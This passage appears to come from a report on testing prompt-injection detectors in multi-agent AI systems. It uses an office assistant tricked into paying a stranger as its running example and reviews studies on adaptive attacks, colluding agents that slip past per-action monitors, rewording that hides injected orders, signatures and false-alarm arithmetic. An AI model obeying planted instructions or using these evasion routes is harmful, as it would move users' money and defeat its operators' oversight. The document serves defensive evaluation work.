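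Large attack collections can have the same problem. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that the prompts in one set of released jailbreaks shared a single underlying request and differed mainly in the text added to the end. A detector that caught every prompt in that set would have been tested on only one request. To fix this, *Beyond AUROC* built a new set with 850 different requests.

A run is also weak evidence about a defence if the attack would have failed anyway. Without a defence, the attacks in Hossain and colleagues' experiment succeeded in 55 of 200 runs, and in 25 of 100 for the two multi-agent versions. If only those 25 runs count as real tests, the upper bound on the share of working attacks that get through is 11.3%, even assuming all 25 are independent.

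None of this makes a perfect score worthless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should change the odds between two possible failure rates, a high one *p*_u and a lower one *p*_s. The odds of the higher rate are multiplied by

((1 − *p*_u) / (1 − *p*_s))^*n*.

If a classifier catches all 55 independent attacks in a test, someone who had thought failure rates of 5% and 10% equally likely should now be about 95% sure of the lower one, because the result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.05. If the two rates were 0.5% and 1%, the factor would be 0.76, and they should be only 57% sure of the lower one. A small test can thus be good evidence against frequent failures and almost no evidence about rare ones. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 independent attacks without a failure.

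These bounds all assume that future attacks come from the same distribution as the test attacks. For the rule-based filter, a perfect score means little even for attacks from that distribution, because Hossain and colleagues took the filter's patterns from the set of attacks they tested it on. They also report no false-alarm rate for any of the three defences, and a defence that refused every request would also have scored perfectly. Their 55 attacks were fixed in advance, so the 5.3% bound doesn't cover an attacker who reads a refusal and tries something else.

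## What changes when several agents pass text to one another?

Most of the tests described so far give one detector a single text. In the office assistant, the stranger's request passes through several agents before any money moves, and each agent writes a new text that may reword the request. The detector reads each message without the rest of the task, and many legitimate messages are also orders. Errors also accumulate over many checks. Researchers have measured how false alarms accumulate and the limits of checking messages in isolation in running multi-agent systems, but the evidence on rewording and order-like messages comes mostly from single texts.

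A test run in a multi-agent system doesn't always measure a multi-agent effect. To check for one, in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose removing the link between the agents and repeating the attack. If it succeeds as often as before, the interaction made no difference.

### Agents reword what they pass on

Suppose the stranger's email bluntly orders the assistant to ignore its instructions and pay a new account. A detector that read the email would probably flag it. But the company's detector reads the mail agent's summary, which might say only that a supplier has asked for payment to a new account. The mail agent would then have removed the signs of an attack just by doing its normal job, without the stranger disguising anything.

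Yang and colleagues point out that a summary or translation can drop the origin or purpose that a later decision depends on, even when every exchange between agents is valid on its own. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes contaminated text spreading through summaries and stored memory. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) traced such paths in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Planted text moved through files, memory and work delegated to sub-agents before it led to a consequential action. The tests produced 502 multi-step attacks on Claude Code and 757 on Codex that left the user's own task intact. The number of attempts varied, so these counts can't be read as success rates.

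None of this shows how often an attack gets past a detector after an agent summarizes it. Karne's guards flagged indirect requests far less often than blunt ones, but the rewordings were part of the test design and didn't come from agents doing their work. The effect of an agent's own summaries is therefore an inference, and it depends on how many planted requests remain in the summaries.

Suppose a detector misses 10% of attacks in raw emails and 60% of those in summaries, and half of all planted requests survive summarization in a form that the next agent would act on. Checking only the summaries lets through 0.5 × 60% = 30% of the attacks. Checking only the emails lets through about 0.5 × 10% = 5%, because the mail agent's summary also removes half of the requests that the detector missed. If only one request in ten survived, the figures would be 6% and 1%. Whenever rewording raises the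 miss rate, checking the raw emails lets through fewer attacks than checking the summaries. Checking the summaries is still useful for instructions that enter later, for example through the mail agent's memory.

Rewording can also protect the system. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others, occasionally turned a harmful subtask into a protective one. *INFUSE* (2026) tests paraphrasing as a defence. A model rewrites each tool output as neutral, factual text before the agent reads it, which should remove the commanding tone of an injection. But the rewriter keeps numbers and structured data unchanged, so the stranger's account number would stay in the text.

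Deliberate summarising can also make agents worse at their task. In *ORBIT*, a framework for testing attacks and defences in multi-agent systems, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) had a separate model summarise tool outputs for a team of coding agents. The share of software issues that the team resolved fell by 9.2 percentage points, whether or not there was an attack.

### One message without its context

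The planning agent might order a payment of €1,200 to a certain account. Whether that order results from an attack depends on which account the caterer's invoice gave, and the order doesn't contain that information.

More context can change a model's verdict. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) studies injections into medical systems, including MDAgents, in which several agents discuss a case. In cases where the system had chosen the attacker's target, a checker compared the injected text with the observations in the case. It judged the text unsupported in 84.0% of these cases for MDAgents and 84.5% for a single Llama model. The similar figures suggest that the benefit comes from comparing the text with evidence and doesn't depend on the number of agents.

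Splitting work between agents removes some of this context. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) found multi-agent systems more vulnerable than single agents in most of the configurations it tested. Teams of specialists did better on harmless tasks but were up to 3.8 times as vulnerable, so someone choosing a design by its performance on harmless tasks would have picked the riskier one.

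Hagag and colleagues tested a monitor that judged each action separately as coding agents worked on several issues in the same software project. When one compromised agent tried to slip in vulnerabilities, the monitor cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 12%. But when two agents colluded, each agent's actions could look harmless on their own, and the attack succeeded 30% of the time with or without the monitor.

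Giving a guardian agent access to the history didn't solve this. It also cut the single agent's success to 12%, but the colluding pair succeeded 34% of the time. The intervals around these figures are wide (19% to 44% for the 30%), so the test could have missed a modest benefit from the history. Both defences were prompted language models judging actions. A detector that reads one message at a time has even less information, but how much worse it would do can only be inferred.

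### Legitimate messages are instructions too

A detector that screens tool results can use the simple rule that data shouldn't contain instructions. *No More, No Less* (2026) includes two defences that apply this rule by prompting a language model to check whether a text contains any instruction. The rule suits a bank's transaction history, but agents also send each other legitimate instructions. If the planning agent tells the payments agent to pay an invoice, a detector that applied the rule correctly would flag that message every time.

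Fine-tuning on messages between agents would not fully solve the problem, because the same words can deserve different labels. Suppose that of every 1,000 payment orders with a certain wording, 999 trace back to real invoices and one traces back to a stranger's email. The score that minimizes the usual training loss is 0.001 for all of them, so a threshold low enough to flag the bad order would also flag the 999 good ones. More examples of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. To separate the orders, the detector needs another input, such as a record of where the account number came from.

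This argument doesn't give a false-alarm rate for real traffic between agents. The closest evidence is Shire and Kim's finding that harmless single texts caused more false alarms when phrased as instructions. Messages that delegate work probably belong to this group, but an operator would have to measure the false-alarm rate on the system's own messages.

### False alarms add up over a task

If a detector has a false-alarm rate *F* and checks *n* harmless messages independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is

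1 − (1 − *F*)^*n*.

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per message and 30 messages per task, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. If every alarm stops the task, the company loses about a quarter of its harmless tasks. To lose only 1% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.034% per message, or 1 in 3,000. Even at the higher rate of 0.05%, the best detector that Jacob and colleagues tested caught fewer than half of the attacks.

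False alarms aren't fully independent in practice. If a detector always flags the payments agent's standard confirmation, every task with a payment fails and other tasks are unaffected. At the same average rate per message, this clustering means fewer tasks have an alarm. In the extreme case, each task's 30 messages are either all flagged or all passed, so a 1% false alarm rate per message makes only 1% of tasks fail. This clustering is one reason to measure blocked tasks directly, as Liu did for single agents.

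In a multi-agent system tested by Hagag and colleagues, the monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless coding tasks, but the share of tasks completed didn't change measurably because the agents could try again. The formula therefore gives the share of tasks that are interrupted, and how many of those are lost depends on the response to an alarm. Retrying works when an edit to a file is blocked, but it would work less well if the office assistant left the caterer's invoice out of a summary without telling anyone. Hagag and colleagues also found that raising the monitor's threshold removed the false alarms but increased the compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%.

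### When a second check helps

Extra checks cause more false alarms, but they also give the defender more chances to catch an attack. If each detector misses an attack with probability *m*, independently of the others, all *k* detectors miss it with probability *m*^*k*. Three detectors that each miss 20% would together miss only 0.8%.

Multiplying the miss rates is wrong when the detectors miss the same attacks. Two copies of one detector give the same text the same score, so the second copy catches nothing new. Different detectors can also share blind spots, for instance because their developers used the same public datasets. A simple model splits the attacks into a share *b* that defeats every detector and a remainder that each detector misses independently with probability *q*. The combined miss rate is then

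*b* + (1 − *b*)*q*^*k*.

The table compares three cases in which each detector misses 20% of attacks. In the middle case, 10% of attacks get past every detector, and each detector misses one in nine of the rest.

| Number of checks | Missed, independent detectors | Missed, half of misses shared | Missed, identical detectors | False alarms, independent detectors at 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.0% |
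| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 20% | 4.9% |

When detectors miss some of the same attacks, adding a second detector catches nearly all the attacks that extra detectors can catch. Each detector after that catches almost no more attacks but still adds false alarms.

Placing the same detector at every boundary in the office assistant can add many false alarms while catching few additional attacks. The harmless messages in a task differ from one another, so each one could set off a separate false alarm. The stranger's request may stay much the same from one message to the next, so a detector that misses it once is likely to miss it again. If an agent rewords the request along the way, the detector may then catch it or may still miss it.

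A second check is more useful if it works from different information. For instance, checking three versions of each web page more than halved the misses of the model that Chen and colleagues prompted. The payments agent's list of approved accounts differs even more from a detector, because it doesn't depend on wording. The list can still fail on the same attack as the detector, for example if the stranger's account is already on it, but there is little reason to expect both to fail together.

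Agreement among agents needs the same caution. Yang and colleagues note that agents that share a model, prompt or source of evidence can make correlated mistakes, so a unanimous vote may be little more reliable than one agent's vote.

### A test with six agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested detectors at every agent boundary. In their system, an orchestrator and five specialist agents (retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output) analyse company filings. In their threat model, the attacker controls some content that an agent processes, such as a document or database record, but doesn't control any agent. An attack succeeds if an agent acts outside its permitted role.

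They defined 14 types of attack in four groups and wrote 50 attack texts for each type. They ran each type on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate among the three models. At the baseline, system prompts told the agents to reject unauthorised requests. Paul and Nandy then added four defences, separately and together:

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Manipulated orchestrator |
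|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks at every agent boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool access limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection on message traffic | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The boundary checks cut successful injections through tool outputs from 43% to 9.5%. Each check combined a classifier with a format check and a length limit, so this drop isn't due to the classifier alone. Injections in messages between agents still succeeded 31% of the time, possibly because the classifier, which Paul and Nandy trained to separate instructions from data, couldn't tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones. But the length limit should have lowered the average for this group at least a little, because it was meant to prevent one of the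 four attack types, which floods the receiving agent with long messages.

The classifier had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. Paul and Nandy's example workflow has 15 messages between agents. If false alarms were independent, they would interrupt about 29% of harmless workflows (1 − 0.977^15).

Other figures are hard to reconcile with the design. With 50 attack texts for each of four types, an average success rate must be a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, so the 2.8%, 4.6% and 1.2% in the table can't be simple averages of such tests, though extra runs might explain them. Paul and Nandy give 4.2% as the overall success rate with all four defences, but weighting the last row by the number of attack types gives 3.2%.

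The combined defences also seem to work better than they would if their effects were independent. Against tool outputs, multiplying the four separate reductions gives an attack success rate of 6.6%, but the table shows 4.6%. The combined defences also did better than this calculation predicts for user input and messages between agents, and worse only for the manipulated orchestrator. This could happen if each defence catches attacks that the others miss, but a single table of averages is not enough to establish that.

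The test shows that different defences cover different channels more reliably than it establishes any exact rate. Paul and Nandy refined their attack texts against the system prompts, not against the four new defences. They also didn't repeat the attacks on a single agent. An agent that reads a poisoned document may follow it just as often when it works alone, so the other five agents may not have contributed to the 43%.

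### What a signature proves

Message signing had the most striking result, cutting successful injections in messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%. The sending agent uses a secret key to compute a signature from the text, and the recipient checks it with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key signed this exact text, so the check exposes forged senders and later changes.

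A valid signature doesn't prove that the content is safe. If the stranger's email persuades the mail agent to recommend a payment, the mail agent signs that recommendation like any other summary. Paul and Nandy explain their result by saying that injected instructions can't forge signatures. But one of the attack types they list is a compromised agent that puts instructions in its own output, and such an agent doesn't need to forge a signature. The fall to 2.8% is easiest to understand if most of the test messages came from outside the signing process, but the real danger in the office assistant is a validly signed message with bad content.

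Their signed messages also carried a provenance record listing the original agent, the task and earlier contributors. Such a record could help the payments agent detect that a request began with an outside email. Agents would have to preserve the record in every summary, and the system would need a rule for which actions outside content may trigger.

Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, distinguished attacks that signatures can catch from those that can be detected only by reading the messages. They studied teams of four agents that pass a task along without a central coordinator. Each agent signs its message together with a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous one, which links the messages in a chain. One agent in each team was malicious and used one of 13 types of attack.

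The cryptographic checks caught four of the 13 attack types, including rewriting the user's task and tampering with the record of completed work. In the other nine, the malicious agent followed the signing rules but sent harmful content, such as a false answer or a request for another agent's memories. To find these, a language model had to read the whole chain. It identified the malicious agent in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the attack type.

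Laws and colleagues told this auditor that an attack had occurred and asked which agent was responsible, so the test gives no false-alarm rate. With four agents to choose from, a random guess would be right about a quarter of the time. The results show that the complete chain usually contained enough information to identify the responsible agent, but the test didn't measure whether a model could pick out the attacked tasks among thousands of harmless ones.

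### Following an attack from agent to agent

An attack can also spread because agents persuade one another. Pai (2026), in *Blind Spots in the Guard*, found that debate between agents amplified attacks on a weaker model but dampened them on a stronger one. Pai also found that detectors missed far more injections when the injected text blended in with the surrounding document. Some newer defences therefore try to trace how an attack spreads through the whole conversation.

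*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacking agents from infected ones, which start with a correct answer and later adopt the attacker's. If a defence blocks only the original attacker, infected agents can still persuade others. INFA-Guard represents the team as a graph, with agents as nodes and message channels as links. A neural network takes as input each agent's latest reply, how that reply differs from the previous one, and the average over all rounds. It then estimates separately whether the agent is attacking and whether it is infected. Because infection spreads from other agents, training penalises the network for labelling an agent as infected when that agent has no suspicious neighbour. INFA-Guard replaces suspected attackers with copies of a benign agent and uses a language model to correct infected agents' replies.

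Zhou and colleagues tested INFA-Guard on teams with randomly arranged links, using GPT-4o-mini for the agents. They measured the share of agents that behaved wrongly after three rounds. INFA-Guard reduced it from 67.5% to 2.1% for attacks through tools, and from 38.3% to 6.1% for attacks through memory. When attackers argued for wrong answers to common-sense questions, the share fell only from 59.3% to 23.3%. Without retraining, INFA-Guard also reduced errors in a team of 50 agents, from 17.3% to 9.2%. It needs labelled examples of simulated attacks, and it can't act until it has data from at least one round.

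*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also searches for the source of the harm. It represents each agent in each round as a separate node, and a small network scores every reply for risk. Starting from each of the three riskiest nodes, a language model with 4 billion parameters moves step by step to connected nodes, reading their messages, memories and tool results, until it ends the search. Another model then identifies which of these nodes are harmful and which came first. PropGuard repairs the sources and reruns everything that depended on them.

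The table shows the share of agents that behaved wrongly in Yan and colleagues' own tests on randomly linked teams. Qwen3Guard, one of the guards that Karne tested, judges each text on its own, without tracing the connections between agents.

| Attack | No defence | Qwen3Guard | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, common sense | 44.7% | 25.3% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Wrong answers, general knowledge | 44.3% | 22.0% | 17.7% | 12.3% |
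| Wrong answers, mathematics | 26.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% | 6.0% |
| Attacks through tools | 48.3% | 19.7% | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| Attacks through memory | 45.7% | 22.0% | 12.3% | 7.7% |

PropGuard did best against all five attacks. But Qwen3Guard beat INFA-Guard on two of them, so tracing connections isn't always better than reading each text well. INFA-Guard also did worse here than in its developers' tests. Against attacks through tools, it cut the share of misbehaving agents by 63%, compared with 97% in the original paper. New defences often look best in their own developers' experiments, so PropGuard may also do worse when others test it.

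In one experiment, Yan and colleagues measured how much context helps PropGuard. When it could read only the agents' replies, and not their incoming messages, memories or tool results, 23.0% of agents still misbehaved after attacks through tools, compared with 7.3% for the full version. Unlike most evidence on missing context, this comparison comes from a multi-agent system with everything else held constant.

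These tests differ from the office assistant in important ways. In three of the five, the attackers argue for a wrong exam answer, which is closer to misinformation than to planting an order in an email. Qwen3Guard was built to recognise harmful content, so its results are weak evidence of how a detector fine-tuned on injections would perform. The main results for INFA-Guard and PropGuard come from runs with an attack, so they don't measure how often either would disturb a harmless task.

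Yan and colleagues applied the defences after the agents had completed three rounds. That leaves time to correct an exam answer, but if the payments agent has already sent the money, rerunning the conversation won't bring it back.

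## How far do measured rates hold when attackers can try again?

If the stranger's first email gets no money out of the office assistant, the stranger can send another one tomorrow. Most of the detection rates quoted so far don't account for this, because they come from tests with a static attacker, who works through a fixed set of attacks regardless of the results. Shire and Kim, for example, specify that their attacker draws texts from six types of injection and gets no feedback from the detector. An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing what fails. Even a leave-one-dataset-out test is static, since its attacks are new to the detector but nobody revises them. Some newer benchmarks test both kinds of attacker. Chen and colleagues' collection of web pages, for example, has an added part in which a language model revises each failed injection based on the agent's response.

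The detection rate on a fixed set of attacks is an upper bound on the rate against a capable adaptive attacker. Suppose a detector flags 95 of 100 attacks in the set. An attacker who learns which five got through can send only those five, and the detection rate drops from 95% to zero without the attacker writing anything new. An adaptive attacker can use any attack inside or outside the set, so the best one available works at least as well as the set's average. The detector may still catch a clumsy attacker more often than it caught the fixed attacks.

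### The chance of at least one success

If each try gets past the detector with probability *m*, the miss rate, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries gets past is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*.

This is the formula for false alarms over a task, with misses in place of false alarms.

| Miss rate per try | 10 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
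| 1% | 9.6% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

A detector that catches 95% of attacks would almost certainly let at least one through in 100 tries. To keep the chance of any getting through in 100 tries below 5%, it could miss no more than about 1 attack in 1,950. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need to run about 5,800 independent attacks without a miss.

### Why real tries aren't independent

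Real attacks can succeed more or less often than the formula predicts. Putting an average success rate into the formula gives too high a result whenever the chance of success varies between targets. Suppose that each try succeeds 10% of the time against half of all systems and never against the other half, for an average of 5%. After 100 tries against each system, an attacker has broken into practically all of the first half and none of the second, so the success rate is 50%, not the 99% that the formula gives. The formula also overestimates success when attackers repeat themselves, because sending the same text to the same detector again gains nothing.

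Attackers succeed more often when they can learn from earlier tries. *CoER* (2026) gave an attacking model at most three tries per task against a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. The attacker succeeded in 38.75% of 1,187 cases when it could see its earlier tries and their consequences, and in 29.57% when it could see neither. The true benefit of feedback may be somewhat smaller than this difference, because the attacker may have learned to rely on feedback in training and so done worse without it than an attacker that never had it.

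Which effect is larger depends on the test. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong injection succeeded 4.7% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The rate was 33.6% with ten tries and 63% with 100, while the formula predicts 38% and 99%. We would expect a small gap at ten tries and a large one at 100 if some targets fail early and others hardly ever fail.

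### Anthropic's figures for one try and for many

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports a similar pair of numbers for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers' success rate was roughly 0.1% on a single attempt and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. These figures are compatible with independent tries. The formula gives 9.5% for a single-attempt rate of exactly 0.1%, but a rate that rounds to 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, for which the formula gives 4.9% to 13.9%.

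These rates also measure a model's defences as a whole. Anthropic counts training, system prompts, classifiers and probes among these, so the 0.1% is not the miss rate of any single detector. Anthropic concludes that protection at this level will never be complete, so it also restricts what its agents can reach.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 comes closer to isolating a detector's effect, because it gives results with and without "prompt injection probes". These probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, as a detector placed there would. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger attacker, trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the results for models that reasoned before answering.

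| Attacker | Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| First | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| First | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Stronger | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
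| Stronger | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Stronger | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

If each attempt independently had a 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts at each scenario would breach about 39 of the 40. The first attacker breached 18, so its successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut successful attempts on Opus 5 by four fifths but didn't reduce the number of scenarios breached. That cut makes little difference to an attacker who has 200 tries and needs one success.

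Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test. The attackers had trained on the same 40 scenarios, whereas real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and risk detection with each attempt. The rows also mix responses from different models, because when another of Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked a request to Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. With the first attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5.1.

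### A low rate can go out of date

A rate measured on fixed attacks changes when the tester updates the set, even without an adaptive attacker. In July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reported attack success rates for Opus 5 on another Gray Swan benchmark of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15. By September, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, Anthropic was reporting 0.4% and 4.8% for the same model. The September runs also allowed other models to answer blocked requests, but Anthropic found that this didn't make attacks on the benchmark more successful.

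A near-zero success rate can also mean that the attacks no longer suit the target. Attacks collected in Gray Swan's public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a new automated attacker, which could still reliably get them to follow planted instructions. Every model's resistance fell considerably as the attacker became more capable. The planted instructions asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so a model's caution about harmful actions gave it little protection. The tests ran the Gemini models without their external defences, so the results apply to the models and not to detectors.

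### When the attacker can read the detector's score

The best-known adaptive evaluation, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), tested twelve published defences, including detectors, against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack method that seemed most likely to work, from automated search to a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences' original papers had reported almost no successful attacks, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

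Three of the twelve were small fine-tuned classifiers: ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard and PIGuard. A fourth filter, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. Of the other eight, three relied on added prompts, three on training the model itself, and two on information hidden from the attacker. Data Sentinel, one of the last two, uses a fine-tuned language model, but it works by checking whether that model can still complete a secret task after reading the text.

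The automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. After each try, the search received the detector's verdict and confidence score. The human participants had less information but still produced 123 successful injections under the strictest setting.

The 71% comes from a search that kept revising its texts in response to the scores, so it isn't the share of all attacks that PIGuard misses. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Many of the successful texts were neither obviously harmful nor clearly meant to override the user. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because a detector that flagged these texts would also flag many more harmless ones. Combining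 several detectors didn't stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

### When the attacker learns only whether it worked

The stranger who emails the office assistant never sees the detector's score, but does find out whether the money arrives. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on this kind of feedback. Its automated attacker plants a text that the agent will read while handling several different user requests, and receives only a count of how many times the agent carried out the planted task. The attacker gets six rounds of revision.

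Ma and colleagues tested ten defences: the same three fine-tuned detectors, two prompting methods, a language model that removes injected text from tool outputs, and four systems that restrict what the agent may do. They compared their adaptive attack with AgentDojo's fixed attack. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the fixed attack never succeeded against PIGuard, but the adaptive attack succeeded 28.0% of the time. Against ProtectAI, the success rate was 7.2% for the fixed attack and 15.4% for the adaptive one.

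The detectors still helped against the adaptive attacker, which succeeded 52.4% of the time without any defence. PIGuard cut successful attacks by nearly half and ProtectAI by about 70%. But with either detector, the agent also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks on every model tested. ProtectAI's better result may be partly due to indiscriminate flagging, since version 2 raised many false alarms in Liu's test on AgentDojo.

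A low attack success rate can also come from the agent's model rather than the detector. The fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any detector in front of that model would have seemed excellent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, which resists injections better than GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacker succeeded against PIGuard only 4.6% of the time.

The success rate also depended on how specific the user's request was. When the user stated the action and all its details, the adaptive attack on GPT-4o-mini got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time. The rate was 54.2% when the user left the action itself to the material the agent would read, such as a to-do list. An injection in that material doesn't need to look like an instruction, because the user has already told the agent to take its tasks from there. The office assistant is in this position whenever someone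 tells it to deal with whatever is in the inbox.

An adaptive test doesn't measure the worst case either. Ma and colleagues ran four earlier adaptive attacks with the same budget as their own. Against PIGuard, the best of the four succeeded 18.1% of the time, compared with 28.0% for theirs. Against some weak defences, their attacker did worse than the fixed attack because they required its texts to differ from every attack it started from. A tester should therefore run both fixed and adaptive attacks and take the higher success rate as the better estimate of the risk.

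### Hundreds of rounds against one target

A short adaptive test can also miss a weakness. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) covers more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations of a chatbot, one of them undefended. The attacker tried to extract three secrets from the system prompt, sending ten attacks per round and using the chatbot's replies to plan the next round. The attacks were direct injections, and none of the configurations included a fine-tuned detector. The closest was an input screen that combined fixed patterns with a general language model as judge.

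After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, most of the defended chatbots had begun to leak, but none had revealed all of its secrets. In longer runs, all five defences that relied on a single safeguard around the model's input or prompt failed, the input screen in round 39 and the other four between rounds 49 and 277. The attacker typically got nothing or a few fragments of the prompt for a long time, then most or all of the secrets in a single round, so an operator can't assume from a long run of failed attacks that the next hundred will fail too.

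Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, and that only a fixed check on the chatbot's output held. Combined defences did a little better than that in their own results. With all the safeguards except the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret counts for 0.30, so no secret got out. The order in which the single defences failed is also uncertain, because it seems to rest on one long run for each.

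### What slows a persistent attacker

Many attackers don't adapt. Someone who copies a known injection into thousands of emails behaves much like the static attacker in a benchmark, and a held-out detection rate can predict fairly well how often such attacks will be caught if their texts resemble those in the test. But sending an attack to many people is also a way of trying again. If an attacker sends varied texts to 1,000 companies and each text has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 63%. A vendor that supplies the same detector to all of them should therefore expect an incident, even though each company's risk is small.

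Operators can also notice repeated attempts. With a miss rate of 5%, an attacker needs 20 independent tries on average, and the detector flags 19 of them. If the company blocks a sender after three flagged messages, the chance of a success before the block is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, instead of 99% for 100 tries. Blocking only works if the company can tell that the messages come from the same person. Nineteen alerts from one address in an afternoon would stand out even among 20 false alarms a day, but the same number from different addresses over several months probably wouldn't. Limits on attempts also don't stop tries the operator never sees, such as those an attacker makes on a private copy of a publicly released detector.

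Hiding the detector's score should slow an attacker's learning, because a bare success or failure carries much less information. The results for PIGuard are consistent with this, with attackers' success rate at 71% when they could read the score and 28.0% when they couldn't. But the two tests also used different budgets and target models, so hiding the score may not explain the whole difference. Even with the score hidden, the success rate was well above the 0% measured for the fixed attack.

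Finally, a text that gets past the detector must still work on the agent. If the agent follows 40% of the injections that reach it, about the rate Biswas measured, a 5% miss rate gives a 2% chance of success per try. The chance of at least one success is then 33% after 20 tries, compared with 64% if every missed injection worked, and 87% after 100 tries. The injection results of Nasr and colleagues and Ma and colleagues already account for this, because they counted only attacks that the agent carried out. But their attacks had to work on only one agent. In the office assistant, the stranger's request would also have to survive the mail agent's summary and get the planning agent to act on it, which could make each try less likely to succeed.

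## How can a defender find the gaps first?

The company that runs the office assistant can attack its own detector before an outsider does. Unlike an outsider, it can record everything the detector reads, count false alarms as well as misses, and switch the detector off to see what an attack would have done. The eight-step procedure below starts with harmless text from the system itself, because that text is needed to set a realistic threshold, and a detection rate means little without one.

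### 1. Record harmless tool outputs and messages

Testers can record live traffic or run the agents in a clean test environment. Live traffic has the right mix of subjects and formats, but it contains personal data and perhaps attacks, so someone has to review it. If no outsider can write to the test environment, every text in it is harmless, as in Liu's replay of AgentDojo's tool calls, but the records may be tidier than real ones. Live traffic is therefore better for measuring false alarms, and the clean environment for planting attacks.

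Messages between agents take more work to collect than tool outputs, because a language model may word the same message differently on each run, while a replayed tool call returns the same record every time. The tester has to run the agents several times on each harmless task and save the messages they send one another.

Each record should contain the exact string the detector receives, including field names, tags and line breaks, because the format alone can change the score. It should also identify the sender, the recipient and the task. Recording the task lets the tester follow Liu's advice to express false alarms as the number of tasks they block, which is the effect users notice.

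The number of texts depends on the precision needed. To estimate a false-alarm rate *F* to within a margin *e* with 95% confidence takes about

*n* = 1.96² · *F*(1 − *F*) / *e²*

independent texts. For a rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.0099 / 0.000025, or about 1,500. A margin of a tenth of a point would take 38,000. The texts also have to be independent, and 1,500 payment confirmations that differ only in the amount are worth little more than one. The office assistant produces 2,000 messages a day, but a sample from a single day would probably miss the payroll run and the month-end invoices, so the tester should spread it over several weeks.

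### 2. Set the threshold on one set and measure on another

The tester splits the harmless records in two, sets the threshold on one part and measures false alarms on the other. Measuring on the part that set the threshold would give 1% whatever the true rate was. Splitting by task or week is better than splitting by message, because near-identical messages from one task could otherwise end up in both parts.

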